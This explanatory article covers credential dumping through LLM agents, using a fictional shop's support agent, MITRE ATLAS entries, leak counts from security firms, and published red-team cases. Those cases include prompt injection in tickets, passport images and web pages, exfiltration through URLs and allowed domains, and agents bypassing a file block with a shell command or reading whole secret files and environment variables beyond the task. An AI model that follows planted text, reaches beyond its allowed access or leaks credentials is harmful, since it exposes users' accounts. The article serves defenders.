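# Credential dumping through LLM agents: how one leaked record can defeat a login

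## Credentials, logins and agents that use tools

Credential dumping is the extraction of stored passwords, tokens and keys from a computer system. Attackers have done it for decades, mostly by reading the memory and files of machines they had already broken into. LLM agents give them another way to do it. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to query a database, read a file or send an email, and reading the results. Companies connect agents to customer databases, shared drives, mailboxes and code repositories, which all tend to contain credentials. If an agent reveals one to the wrong person, that person may be able to log in as someone else or, in the worst-designed systems, as any user.

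### Who is asking, and what they may do

Two separate checks protect an account. Authentication verifies that someone or something is who or what they claim to be, as TechTarget's trade glossary *Authentication and access control* defines it. Authorization determines what they may then do, using rules that IDPro, a professional association for digital identity, calls "access policy".

Authentication and authorization can each fail while the other works. An online shop with a flawless login page may still show one customer another customer's address. A failure of authentication is worse, because someone who logs in as another user gets all of that user's permissions, even when the authorization rules are applied correctly.

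A credential is data that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. Usage in this field is loose (in NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity, the US standards institute warns that many of the terms have no single, consistent definition), so it is worth fixing four of them:

- A password hash is the output of a one-way function applied to a password. The server keeps the hash, applies the function to whatever the user types at the next login, and compares the two. Nobody can run the function backwards, but someone who has the hash can run guesses through it until one matches.
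- A session token is a long random value that the server issues after a login. The browser sends it back with every later request, usually in a cookie, which spares the user from typing the password on each page.
- An API key is a string that identifies a program, or the program's owner, to another service. A shop's server might send one to a payment provider with each charge.
- A signing key is a secret with which a server creates tokens that it will later accept as genuine. Whoever has the key can make new tokens as well as copy old ones.

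Session tokens and most API keys are bearer credentials: they work for whoever holds them, with no further proof.

### A shop and its support agent

Fernhill is a fictional online shop that sells camping gear and has a support agent on its website. Logged-in customers chat with the agent about their orders, and staff use the same agent to work through support tickets. The agent has a query tool, which takes a database query, runs it and returns the matching rows. The tool queries a single database with four tables.

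| Table | What one row holds | Credential in the row |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Customer, items, address, delivery status | None |
| Tickets | A message from the public contact form, with notes by staff | None by design, though people do paste passwords into support forms |
| Users | Name, email address, role (customer, staff or administrator), password hash | The password hash |
| Sessions | Session token, the user it stands for, expiry time | The session token, in the form in which the browser sends it |

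Fernhill's developers were not especially careless here. They hash the passwords. They keep orders and sessions in one database because that is simplest for a small shop, and they gave the agent a general query tool because nobody can predict every question a customer will ask. The tool logs in to the database under a service account (an account that belongs to a program), no matter who is chatting.

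### One turn of the loop

Dana, a customer, asks when her tent will arrive. Four things happen.

1. The request. A program that surrounds the model puts together a single text out of Fernhill's standing instructions, a description of the query tool, Dana's customer number and her question. This text is the context window: everything the model has before it when it writes its next output.
2. The tool call. The model's first output is a short structured text that names the query tool and supplies a query for Dana's latest order. The model has no connection to the database of its own. The surrounding program reads the call and runs the query.
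3. The tool result. The database returns a row. The program converts the row to text and adds it to the context window.
4. The reply. The program runs the model again on the lengthened text. This time the output is a sentence for Dana, who learns that her tent will come on Thursday. If the row had lacked the date, the output might have been a second tool call, and the loop would have gone round again.

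Step 3 is ordinary practice. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020). According to ATLAS, tool responses commonly become part of the model's context. An agent could hardly work otherwise, since the model can only use a delivery date that is in its context.

Suppose the query in step 2 asked for everything on file about Dana. It would return her row in the users table, including her password hash, and perhaps her row in the sessions table. The reply about the tent might still be harmless. But the hash would now be in the context window, where it usually stays, because on each later turn the program sends the model the conversation so far, including tool results. A question ten minutes later could still lead the model to reveal the hash.

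To the model, the hash is text like any other. A language model breaks its context into tokens (here in the sense of words or fragments of words, no relation to session tokens) and computes from all of them a probability for each one that could come next:

P(next token | instructions, question, tool results, output so far)

The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. No term in the expression marks a string as secret. Chat formats label which text came from the user and which from a tool, and training makes models respond to these labels, but the labels only shift probabilities and don't enforce any restriction.

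A support agent must also copy text accurately, because an order or tracking number with one wrong character is useless. A session token of 32 hexadecimal characters has 16³² possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many for an attacker to guess. But once the token is in the context window, the agent can reproduce it about as easily as a tracking number.

An ordinary web page shows only what its developer coded it to show. If the code displays the delivery date and doesn't use the password hash, the hash can't appear on the page unless there is a bug. An LLM agent chooses what to show in each reply, so it could reveal a hash it has access to. Developers can make a leak less likely by training or instructing the model to withhold secrets, but they can only find out how much less likely by testing it.

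Attackers use prompt injection, text that makes a model follow their instructions. MITRE separates direct from indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat, as any Fernhill customer could. In indirect injection, the instructions are in material that the agent reads while working. For example, a stranger submits a ticket containing instructions through Fernhill's contact form. Days later, a staff member asks the agent to summarise the queue, the query tool returns the stranger's text, and the program places it in the context window with everything else. The staff member has done nothing wrong and may never see the instructions. An agent can also leak a secret without any attack, in answer to an innocent question.

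### Credential dumping before agents and after

In its older sense, credential dumping means extracting login material from an operating system. *OS Credential Dumping* (2017), an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attacks on conventional computers and networks, covers extraction from caches, memory or other structures, normally as hashes or clear-text passwords. On Windows, attackers often target the memory of LSASS, the process that handles logins. The entry lists many practitioners, including APT28, a group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence and that regularly uses password-retrieval tools such as Mimikatz on its victims' machines.

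Attackers can also target the file /etc/shadow, where most modern Linux systems keep their password hashes. MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), a narrower entry on that file and its companion /etc/passwd, describes attackers who copy the contents and crack the hashes offline.

All of this requires the attacker to already have deep access to the machine. On Linux, scraping passwords from memory takes root privileges, the highest the system grants, and by default only root can read /etc/shadow. MITRE advises defenders to watch for processes other than trusted security tools that access LSASS memory.

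ATLAS applies the idea to AI. Like ATT&CK, it is organized into tactics, which are an attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. One tactic is Credential Access, the theft of account names and passwords. The July 2026 release lists operating-system credential dumping under this tactic, with a cross-reference to the original ATT&CK technique. It also lists three techniques that have no ATT&CK original because they need a model or an agent to act on.

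The catalogue entry closest to Fernhill is MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting*, added in November 2025. An attacker with access to an agent uses its tools to retrieve data, then collects any credentials the data contains. MITRE's examples of places to look are document stores, code repositories, email, Slack and note-taking apps. A sessions table in a shop's database is another such place.

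MITRE's *RAG Credential Harvesting* concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches an index of documents and puts the best-matching passages into the model's context window. If someone wrote a password into an internal document and the software indexed that document, an agent can retrieve the password. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* describes attackers who target the keys and connection strings that an agent's tools need to log in to other services. MITRE observes that, for convenience, people often keep these secrets in places less protected than the vaults designed for them.

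MITRE grades all three as "demonstrated", one step below "realized", which means attackers have used the technique in real incidents. It grades smuggling data out through an agent's tools as "realized". The catalogue is therefore good evidence that harvesting credentials through an agent works, but poor evidence of how often attackers do it. The subject is also becoming part of mainstream computer security. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK adds its own AI-focused techniques.

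The biggest change with an agent is where the attacker starts. To dump LSASS memory, an attacker must first take over a Windows machine, whereas an agent already has access. MITRE notes that agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts, and that the people who configure them may connect tools and data sources that users cannot reach directly. At Fernhill, an attacker can start from a chat window that any customer can open, or from a contact form that requires no account.

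This attack also leaves different traces from operating-system credential dumping. When the query tool reads the sessions table, the database log shows one more read by the service account that makes all of the agent's reads. No unusual process touches LSASS and nobody opens /etc/shadow, so a defender who relies on alarms for operating-system dumping would not be alerted.

### What "authentication bypass" means

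Security writers use "authentication bypass" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it is a flaw in the login itself, such as an administrator's page that a developer left without any check, or a check that accepts a malformed token. The attacker presents no valid credential. In the broad sense, it is any way of gaining a user's access without passing the login meant for that user, including using a stolen session token that is still valid. MITRE uses the broad sense when it describes attackers who use stolen access tokens to bypass the typical authentication process. From here on, the term has the broad sense.

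Suppose a Fernhill staff member logs in at nine in the morning with a password and a code from her phone, and the server issues a session token and records it in the sessions table. At ten an attacker obtains that token and loads it into his own browser. He doesn't need a password or a code, because the server has already authenticated the session. This is why MITRE warns that stolen session cookies may bypass some multi-factor authentication. The attack works even though the login page has no bug.

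A stolen password is a slightly different case, because the thief goes through the login under another person's name. ATLAS classes this as abuse of an existing account, under MITRE's *Valid Accounts*, and "impersonation" is the better word for it when the difference matters. That is chiefly when the account has a second factor. A request for a code from the staff member's phone can stop someone who has only her password, but someone who has her session token may never get that request.

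## How stored secrets come within reach of the model

Fernhill's agent can reach session tokens because the developers keep them in the same database as the orders. Developers also leave credentials in several other places where an agent can read them. The surrounding program copies any secret in the agent's instructions into the context window before the model generates any output. A secret in a file, log or table usually enters the context window in the result of a tool call.

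### System prompts, tool schemas and instruction files

Suppose Fernhill adds a tool that notifies a customer's phone when a parcel ships, and the notification service requires an API key with each request. A developer may wrongly conclude that the model needs the key because the model calls the tool. Andrea Chiarelli of the login-software company Auth0 has seen this a few times and describes the result in *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*. The developer lists the key as a required input in the tool schema, the description of the tool that the program sends to the model with every request. The developer then writes the key itself into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context window, so that the model has a value to fill in.

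The key is now in the context on every turn, even when a customer only asks about a tent. The model doesn't need the key, because it only has to choose the phone and word the message, and the code that carries out the call can fetch the key itself. Some developers sense the danger and tell the model never to reveal the key, but Chiarelli doesn't consider that instruction reliable.

Skills can also expose secrets to the model. A skill is a package of written instructions, usually with some scripts, that a user installs so that an agent can do a new kind of task. When the agent uses the skill, the program copies the instructions into the context window, including any Slack token they contain.

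Coding agents also read an instruction file in each software project, where the author explains the project's rules. Radware's *The New .env* reports a search of public GitHub projects that found hundreds with a live password or key in such a file. An author who wants the agent to test against a real database probably finds it quickest to paste in a working command.

### Configuration files and .env files

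Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, such as one for querying a company database. A configuration file lists the servers to start and often includes each one's API key or connection string, a line with a database's address, user name and password. The model doesn't need to read this file, but it is plain text, and a coding agent with a file-reading tool can open it.

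GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, scans the public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub each year. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 24,008 secrets were exposed in MCP configuration files in 2025, and GitGuardian found 2,117 of them to be valid. Some of the other 91% may also have been valid, because GitGuardian can't automatically test ordinary passwords and other secrets without a known format. Google API keys were the most common valid secrets, at 19.2%, followed by connection strings for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, at 14%.

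Developers put keys in configuration files largely because they follow setup guides. GitGuardian observes that popular MCP guides often recommend writing keys straight into configuration files or command lines. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* describes developers copying the sample, adapting it and deploying it. The files are also easy to publish by accident. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the list of allowed MCP servers is part of the settings that engineers check into source control, so a key written into those settings would be shared along with the code.

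A .env file is a short text file of names and values that a program loads when it starts. Developers put passwords there to keep them out of the source code, and they normally set Git, the version-control system, to skip the file. This keeps the passwords off GitHub but doesn't stop an agent on the developer's machine from reading them. Several coding agents have their own ignore file, where a developer can list files the agent shouldn't open. Chiarelli recommends using it but warns that it only governs what the agent reads on its own. It has no effect on a secret that the developer's code has already put into the prompt.

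A case from NordLayer, a security company, shows how an agent can read far more of such a file than its task requires. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an engineer told a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, in an environment configuration file. That file also held production passwords, a token for the internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant needed one line, but it read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to the external AI service.

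TechRadar mentions no outsider who obtained or used the credentials, so the case demonstrates only exposure to an AI provider. It is also a single incident at an unnamed company. NordLayer observed it with AI Scout, a monitoring product it sells, which TechRadar describes in *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*. Still, the circumstances are ordinary, since developers keep credentials together in one file for convenience, and most file-reading tools return the whole file unless the agent requests only part of it.

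### Environment variables

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. By default, the program passes its variables to every program it launches. Chiarelli recommends storing keys in environment variables because code can read a key when it makes a call, without exposing it to the model.

That holds as long as nothing prints them. A coding agent can usually run shell commands, and one short command lists every environment variable and its value. The output enters the context window as a tool result. In the NordLayer case, the assistant later worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the configuration file. It looked for the GitLab token by retrieving all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then reported the leak it had caused and advised replacing the credentials.

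Build servers, the machines that automatically test and release software, hold especially many such variables because they need keys to publish what they build. Microsoft (2026) found that the version of Claude Code for GitHub's build system could expose those secrets when it processed untrusted content from GitHub. Anyone can supply such content by opening an issue on a public project.

A single machine also often holds several copies of the same secret. GitGuardian analysed data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 computers, 59% of them build servers. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. A developer who removes a secret from the .env file may therefore leave about seven copies for an agent to find.

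### Saved command approvals

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before it runs most shell commands. After repeated prompts, many developers choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves the exact command in a settings file inside the project folder, as GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains. If the command contained a password, the file now contains it too, even though the developer only meant to stop the prompts.

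The password was already in the context window, because the model wrote it into the command. After saving, any later session that opens the file loads the password into context again. Once somebody publishes the project, strangers and their agents can read it too.

When Claude Code creates the file, it adds it to the developer's personal list of files that Git should skip, to keep it private. But that list stays on one laptop, so it doesn't cover a copy of the project on another machine. It also doesn't cover a file that somebody has already committed.

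In early November 2026 Apiiro, an application security company, looked for the file on public GitHub. It found 104,185 copies, and iTnews' *Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that 1,122 of them, about 1%, held at least one real secret. Days later GitGuardian published a far higher number, which appears in Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). The counts differ mainly because they cover different things:

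| Count | What it covers | Distinct secrets | Repositories | Did the secrets work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, narrow | Copies of the settings file public on 1–3 November 2026 | 1,379 | 1,105 | Not tested |
| Apiiro, wide | The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts | 2,539 | 1,994 | Not tested |
| GitGuardian | Everything pushed to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 | 23,276 | 5,343 worked when detected |

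Apiiro, GitGuardian and NordLayer all sell products to address the problem they describe, so their counting methods need checking. Apiiro's headline figure of 2,539 covers several kinds of file, and only its narrower count measures saved approvals in the current settings files. GitGuardian's count is more informative about danger because GitGuardian tested the secrets and found that about one in six worked at the time of discovery. The only evidence that Apiiro's secrets worked is that one organisation it notified confirmed its key had been live.

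More than a third of Apiiro's 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. A program with a service-role key bypasses row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each user may read. One file held the owner's password for the database of a medical-records app.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that the company was looking into prevention. He also argued that, since Claude Code excludes the file automatically, people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand. The evidence is against at least part of that argument. Infobae reports that GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets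 on GitHub* reports that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories, Claude co-authored a commit that changed the file.

Ordinary scanning would have caught many of these secrets, but not all. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files. Scanners look for known key formats or long random strings, so they can miss a password typed after a command-line option if it is an ordinary word.

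The leak seems to be shrinking. GitGuardian's monthly count peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, though GitGuardian doesn't know why. A change in how people approve commands may be the reason. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode, where a separate model reviews actions in place of the developer. Fewer prompts should mean fewer saved approvals. This explanation is a guess, and Cherny agreed with a reader who pointed out that the same exposure could occur in auto mode.

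### Program output and debug logs

Programmers often add a line that prints a value, such as a login token, to check that their code is working. This is mostly harmless on the programmer's own screen. But when an agent runs the same code, the surrounding program adds everything the code prints, including the token, to the context window, because the model uses the output to check whether the code worked.

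Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how common this and other leaks are in skills. They took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large public marketplace, on 12 February 2026 and narrowed it down in stages:

| Stage | What the researchers did | Skills left |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Drew a random tenth of the 170,226 skills | 17,022 |
| Keyword search | Looked for key formats and words such as "token" in the descriptions and code | 8,679 |
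| Static filtering | Kept descriptions with signs of credential handling or manipulation, and code that passes a credential to a network, printing or file function | 3,156 |
| Sandbox runs | Ran each remaining skill with mock credentials and kept those with suspicious behaviour | 1,427 |
| Manual review | Compared what each skill did with what it claimed to do | 520 |

The researchers ran Claude Code in an isolated sandbox container and monitored its network traffic, file writes and printed output. They put fake keys in the environment variables, configuration files and login parameters where a skill would expect real ones. Each fake key carried a unique marker, so they could trace it to one skill wherever it turned up.

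Every skill ran three times on an ordinary request, then three more times on content with planted text, such as a web page with an instruction to output the API key. A skill went to manual review if it showed a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attacked run.

Three of the researchers then independently reviewed all 1,427 remaining skills, with strong agreement (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They cleared 907, mostly because those skills had to send credentials to work, as when a skill that posts to Slack sends Slack its token. They judged 437 of the other 520 negligent and 83 malicious. Those 520 skills make up 3.1% of the sample, which would mean roughly 5,200 in the whole marketplace.

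The 520 skills contained 1,708 separate issues. The negligent skills accounted for 1,371 of them:

- printed or logged credentials: 1,007 issues in 352 skills
- credentials written into the code or documentation: 249 issues in 107 skills
- credentials passed insecurely, for example on a command line: 110 issues in 77 skills
- credentials left in temporary files, caches or shell history: 5 issues in 5 skills

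Printed output thus makes up 73.5% of the issues in negligently written skills, or 59% of all 1,708 issues. The share is this high partly because one skill can contain many print statements, and the average here is nearly three. But printed output is also the most common issue when counted by skill, appearing in 352 of the 437. Developers probably overlook leftover print statements because they don't break anything. The skill works, the tests pass, and the output looked private on the developer's machine. In one skill for Google Workspace, a leftover line printed the user's access token and the refresh token, which a program can use to get new access tokens. Someone chatting with the agent could ask to see the tokens in the output.

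Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) exploitable, meaning that each leaked a credential through at least one channel while it ran. The credentials were mock ones, so nobody could have used them to enter a live account.

They also describe these leaks as happening in normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown. The review put 237 of the 520 skills in a group that leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs but did leak when exposed to planted text. Only 283 met the threshold of two leaks on ordinary requests. The other 54 skills reportedly leaked nothing at runtime, which is puzzling because a skill had to show a suspicious runtime sign to reach review. The finding that many skills leak without any attack still holds, but the 89.6% figure should not be relied on.

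Other limits of the method probably make the totals too low. The code analysis tracked credentials only within a single function and only in Python and JavaScript, and the test runs lasted at most two minutes, so they can miss code that activates later. All the skills came from one marketplace, and the study counts an unused skill the same as a popular one.

For 397 of the 520 skills, the researchers had to read the description and the code together to recognise the leak. One malicious skill, weather-data-fetcher, was described as a source of weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. Code that sends a credential somewhere is suspicious only when the skill has no reason to use credentials.

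In 72% of the cases where credentials were written into code, the project's commit messages mentioned an AI coding tool, and Chen and colleagues infer that such tools spread insecure habits. But they don't say how many of the clean skills mention one, and that share could be just as high on a marketplace for agent skills.

Across GitHub as a whole, GitGuardian found that commits co-authored by Claude Code peaked at 31 leaked secrets per 1,000 in August 2025, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits. By December the rate had fallen to 13, effectively the human level, so the gap had closed before Chen and colleagues took their snapshot.

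Deleting a credential from a skill is a weak remedy because skills spread through forks, independent copies of a repository that other people make, and a deletion in the original doesn't carry over to them. To make the copies harmless, the owner has to cancel the credential itself. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, owners removed written-in credentials from 107 repositories, but the same credentials were still in more than 50 forks. The paper also says that developers fixed 91.6% of such cases, which doesn't quite fit with 107 repositories fixed when only 107 skills had the problem. Malicious code spreads the same way. A single payload reached 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 different skill names.

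### Agent memory

A context window normally lasts for one session. To let an agent continue the next day, the surrounding program saves transcripts of earlier sessions, and many agents also write notes for later use. When the program loads these files into a new session, or the agent looks something up in them, their contents return to the context window.

Secrets can get into an agent's memory without a person putting them there. A full transcript includes any key that appeared in a tool result. An agent that has worked out how to deploy a project may write down the steps, including the password it used. Besides the saved approvals, Apiiro found exposed secrets in chat transcripts, memory files, and handoff and deployment notes that developers had committed to GitHub.

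Memory also gathers records that used to be scattered across separate tools. A developer might use a terminal, an editor and several cloud services in a day, each with its own history. If an agent did the work, much of that history is in one set of transcripts. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), which presents a tool for examining these files, points out that transcripts and configuration data can show an attacker active projects and possible paths into connected systems before the attacker tries anything more likely to be detected.

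The security blog ironPeak notes that most experienced developers exclude .env files from Git by habit, but the folders that coding agents create are new and missing from the usual checklists. After OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, became very popular in January 2026, GitGuardian found more than 180 leaked secrets in its users' public workspaces within days, including a token that gave access to a healthcare company's entire corporate documentation.

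The total number of secrets in agent memory is unknown. GitGuardian's figures for developer machines come from malware that didn't reach agents' memory folders, which is one reason GitGuardian thinks the figures are too low.

### Database tables

Fernhill's sessions table is ordinary, since Django, a popular web framework, keeps sessions in the application's own database by default. The model can reach the session tokens because they share a database connection with the orders.

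The database runs any query that the tool's service account has permission to make. Fernhill's developers could have limited the account to certain tables, but that takes planning, and someone has to update the list whenever a new feature needs another table. Granting permission to read everything takes a minute and never causes a permission error. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes an equivalent problem in MCP, where developers can store a data source's credential on the server without role-based access control, which can leave the connection with too many privileges.

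As a result, Dana's permissions as a customer don't affect what the database returns. The system prompt may include an instruction to look up only the orders of the customer in the chat. But if the model queries the sessions table anyway, the database returns the rows because the account making the request has permission to read them.

Secrets in the free text of ordinary tables are harder to keep from the model. About 28% of the leaks that GitGuardian tracks begin entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. People paste credentials into messages and tickets during urgent troubleshooting because a colleague needs access. Fernhill's tickets table will contain some of these credentials, and the support agent has to read that table to do its job. When a staff member asks for a summary of a customer's complaint, any password the customer typed in it enters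 the context window with the rest of the text.

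## How an agent comes to disclose what it can read

Dana can't read Fernhill's sessions table herself, because she has no account on the database and the website shows her only her own orders. But the agent's query tool can read the table, and she can tell the agent what she wants, so the agent offers her a way around the limits on her own account.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. A user with few permissions gets a program with more permissions to act for him, and the system checks only the program's permissions. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, in an article about a compiler that had permission to write to a computer company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output. When one of them entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating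 system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

Fernhill's query tool has the same problem, because the database checks only the service account. The model will usually put Dana's customer number into the query, but the database treats the number as a search value and would also run the query with another customer's number.

TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, published by the AI research team of the security company Trend Micro, describes a test version of a bank's identity check. A customer uploads a passport image, software converts it to text, and an agent copies the name, date of birth and other fields into a database. The customer can see only his own record, but the agent can read and change every record. When the researchers hid instructions in a passport image, the agent followed them and copied other customers' passport details into the attacker's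 record. The website then displayed those details to the attacker for confirmation.

TrendAI considers the root cause to be this gap between the user's permissions and the agent's, rather than the prompt injection. That diagnosis is more useful to a defender because a developer can narrow the gap, but nobody can reliably stop prompt injection. Air Force Times' *Military experts warn security hole in most AI chatbots can sow chaos* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem".

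### Tables, columns and rows

A database administrator can limit an account by table, by column or by row. Fernhill could use all three:

| Permission | A possible rule for the agent's account | What the rule stops | What the agent can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Read orders and tickets, but not users or sessions | Every read of a session token or password hash | All customers' orders and tickets |
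| Column | Read names and email addresses in the users table, but not password hashes | Reads of the hashes | All customers' names and addresses |
| Row | Read only the orders and tickets of the customer in the chat | Reads of other customers' data | Anything secret in that customer's own rows |

Table and column permissions are enough to protect the credentials that Fernhill's software creates, because those are stored in their own tables or columns. They don't help with a password that a customer pasted into a ticket, because the agent needs to read the column that contains it.

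To limit each user to their own rows, the database needs row-level security. The administrator attaches a condition to a table, such as "the customer number in this row belongs to whoever is asking", and the database returns only the rows that meet it. If every query arrives from one service account with no further information, the database can't tell users apart, so row-level security only helps if the program reliably ties each query to the logged-in user.

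In PostgreSQL, superusers and any role with a special bypass attribute skip these conditions altogether, and a table's owner skips them by default. Administrators need accounts like these for backups and repairs. Every Supabase project comes with one, called the service role, and the leaked keys in the previous section belonged to it. According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, Supabase's documentation warns developers never to use this role's key in a browser or expose it to customers.

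A developer who gives the key to an agent may not notice the problem, because every query works. The row-level rules still restrict customers who use the website, but they have no effect on the agent.

### Why an instruction is not an access check

Fernhill's developers might leave the permissions alone and add a line to the system prompt telling the agent never to reveal passwords or tokens. This is much weaker than a database permission. A permission check depends on the account, the table and the operation, not on the conversation, so an attacker can't change the result by rewording a request. The line in the system prompt only makes a leak less likely, and the attacker can add his own text to the agent's input.

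In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Sean Park tested such instructions on Pandora, an agent that Trend Micro built for research. Pandora used a sample database to answer questions. The database held customer data, along with employee records and other tables that Pandora's instructions forbade it to query. When Park posed as a customer and asked directly for employee records, the agent refused. He then supplied invented questions and answers that linked the customer's name with the restricted tables, and repeatedly claimed that all the data concerned that customer. The model wrote the forbidden query, and the database ran it because the agent's account had permission.

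Instructions do reduce leaks, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance is higher for an attacker who learns from each refusal and may be lower for one who repeats the same wording. In another of its experiments, TrendAI needed seven versions of a planted ticket to get one that worked reliably. The programmer Simon Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, calls blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security because attackers can keep trying.

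The model also has to recognise that a request is for a secret before it can refuse. Willison describes an attack by the security company Zenity on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Models often refuse to steal API keys, so the ticket Zenity planted didn't mention API keys, but gave the secret a harmless invented name and described how such a string begins.

A restriction built into one tool can also fail if another tool has the same access. Antigravity, Google's coding environment, normally refuses to open files that the developer has told Git to ignore. In a test by the security company PromptArmor, the agent couldn't open the .env file with its file tools, so it printed the file with a shell command. TechRadar reports a similar case that involved no attack. A company's MCP connection seemed to block certain pages of its internal documentation. An employee asked an assistant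 whether a new API token would offer another route, and it did. In both cases the block applied to only one route, and the underlying account could still read the material.

Rich Harang of Nvidia told developers at the 2025 Black Hat security conference that "if the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it" (SC Media, *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, 2025).

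### Someone asks, someone plants text, or nobody does either

The simplest reason an agent discloses data is that a user asks for it. Pandya (2024), in *Dumping a Database with an AI Chatbot*, describes an early case. He was testing an organisation's systems through Synack, a company that pays outside researchers to find security flaws. On a login page, he entered "admin" as the user name and gained access. Any other string also worked. This was an authentication bypass in the narrow sense, unrelated to AI.

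Kuldeep Pandya asked a chatbot behind the login what it could do, and it replied that it could look up employee data and run database queries. He had it run a query of his own, then asked which database account it used. It answered "postgres", the default name of PostgreSQL's superuser. At his request, the chatbot listed the tables and returned ten rows from one named "person". He later found that he could also read files on the server through it. He didn't need prompt injection tricks, because the chatbot had not been told to refuse and the database account had no limits. Pandya used personal data as his proof and doesn't mention finding credentials, but a superuser can read every table in the database, including any that hold them.

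A stranger who can't reach the chat can still plant text where the agent will read it, for example through Fernhill's contact form. Zenity used email. Many companies automatically turn messages to their support address into tickets in Jira, a program for tracking software tasks, so anyone with an email account could get text to a developer's coding agent. The agent then acts with the developer's access, which is usually much wider than a customer's.

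Third, an agent may disclose data during a routine task with no attacker involved, as in the NordLayer case. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that coding agents also mistakenly exposed material from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. These were screenshots rather than credentials, but an agent can publish a key the same way.

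Filters that look for malicious instructions can't prevent a leak that happens during routine use, because there are no such instructions to find. Tests that include only attacks will miss these leaks too. Limiting what the agent can read protects against leaks whatever their cause.

### Where the text can go

A secret in the agent's context window has to reach the attacker before he can use it. If he is the user in the chat, the agent's reply is enough. If he planted text in a ticket, the reply goes to a member of staff, so he needs another way to receive the secret.

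The model can put the secret in a tool argument, the input it supplies with a tool call. If the tool sends email, the argument becomes the message. In the Antigravity test, PromptArmor hid instructions in a web page with a programming guide. The agent collected cloud access keys from the .env file and gave its browser tool a web address containing the keys. Antigravity lets the browser visit only listed sites, but the default list included a public service where anyone can set up a page and log every request it receives.

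The agent can also write the secret somewhere others can read it, such as a comment on a ticket or a file in a public repository. An attacker can then collect it without running a server to receive it.

An agent can cause an outgoing request without making a tool call. Many chat programs display images in replies by having the user's browser request each one from the address the model wrote. If that address contains a session token, the token ends up in the log of whoever runs the image server, while the user sees at most a broken image.

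Companies restrict which sites an agent can contact to an approved list, and several of the cases Willison has collected involve mistakes in that list. Salesforce's list for its Agentforce product still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers from Noma Security registered it. A list of approved sites also doesn't control whose account on those sites receives the data. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's servers, and PromptArmor's attack had the agent upload the user's files there with the attacker's access key. The attacker could then download the files from his own account.

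Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but not ones Claude had composed, so Claude couldn't put a secret in an address and open it. The tool also accepted links on pages it had already opened, which left a gap that Ayush Paul found. He made a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He also got the user's home city and employer. Leaking a 32-character session token this way would mean following 32 links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened.

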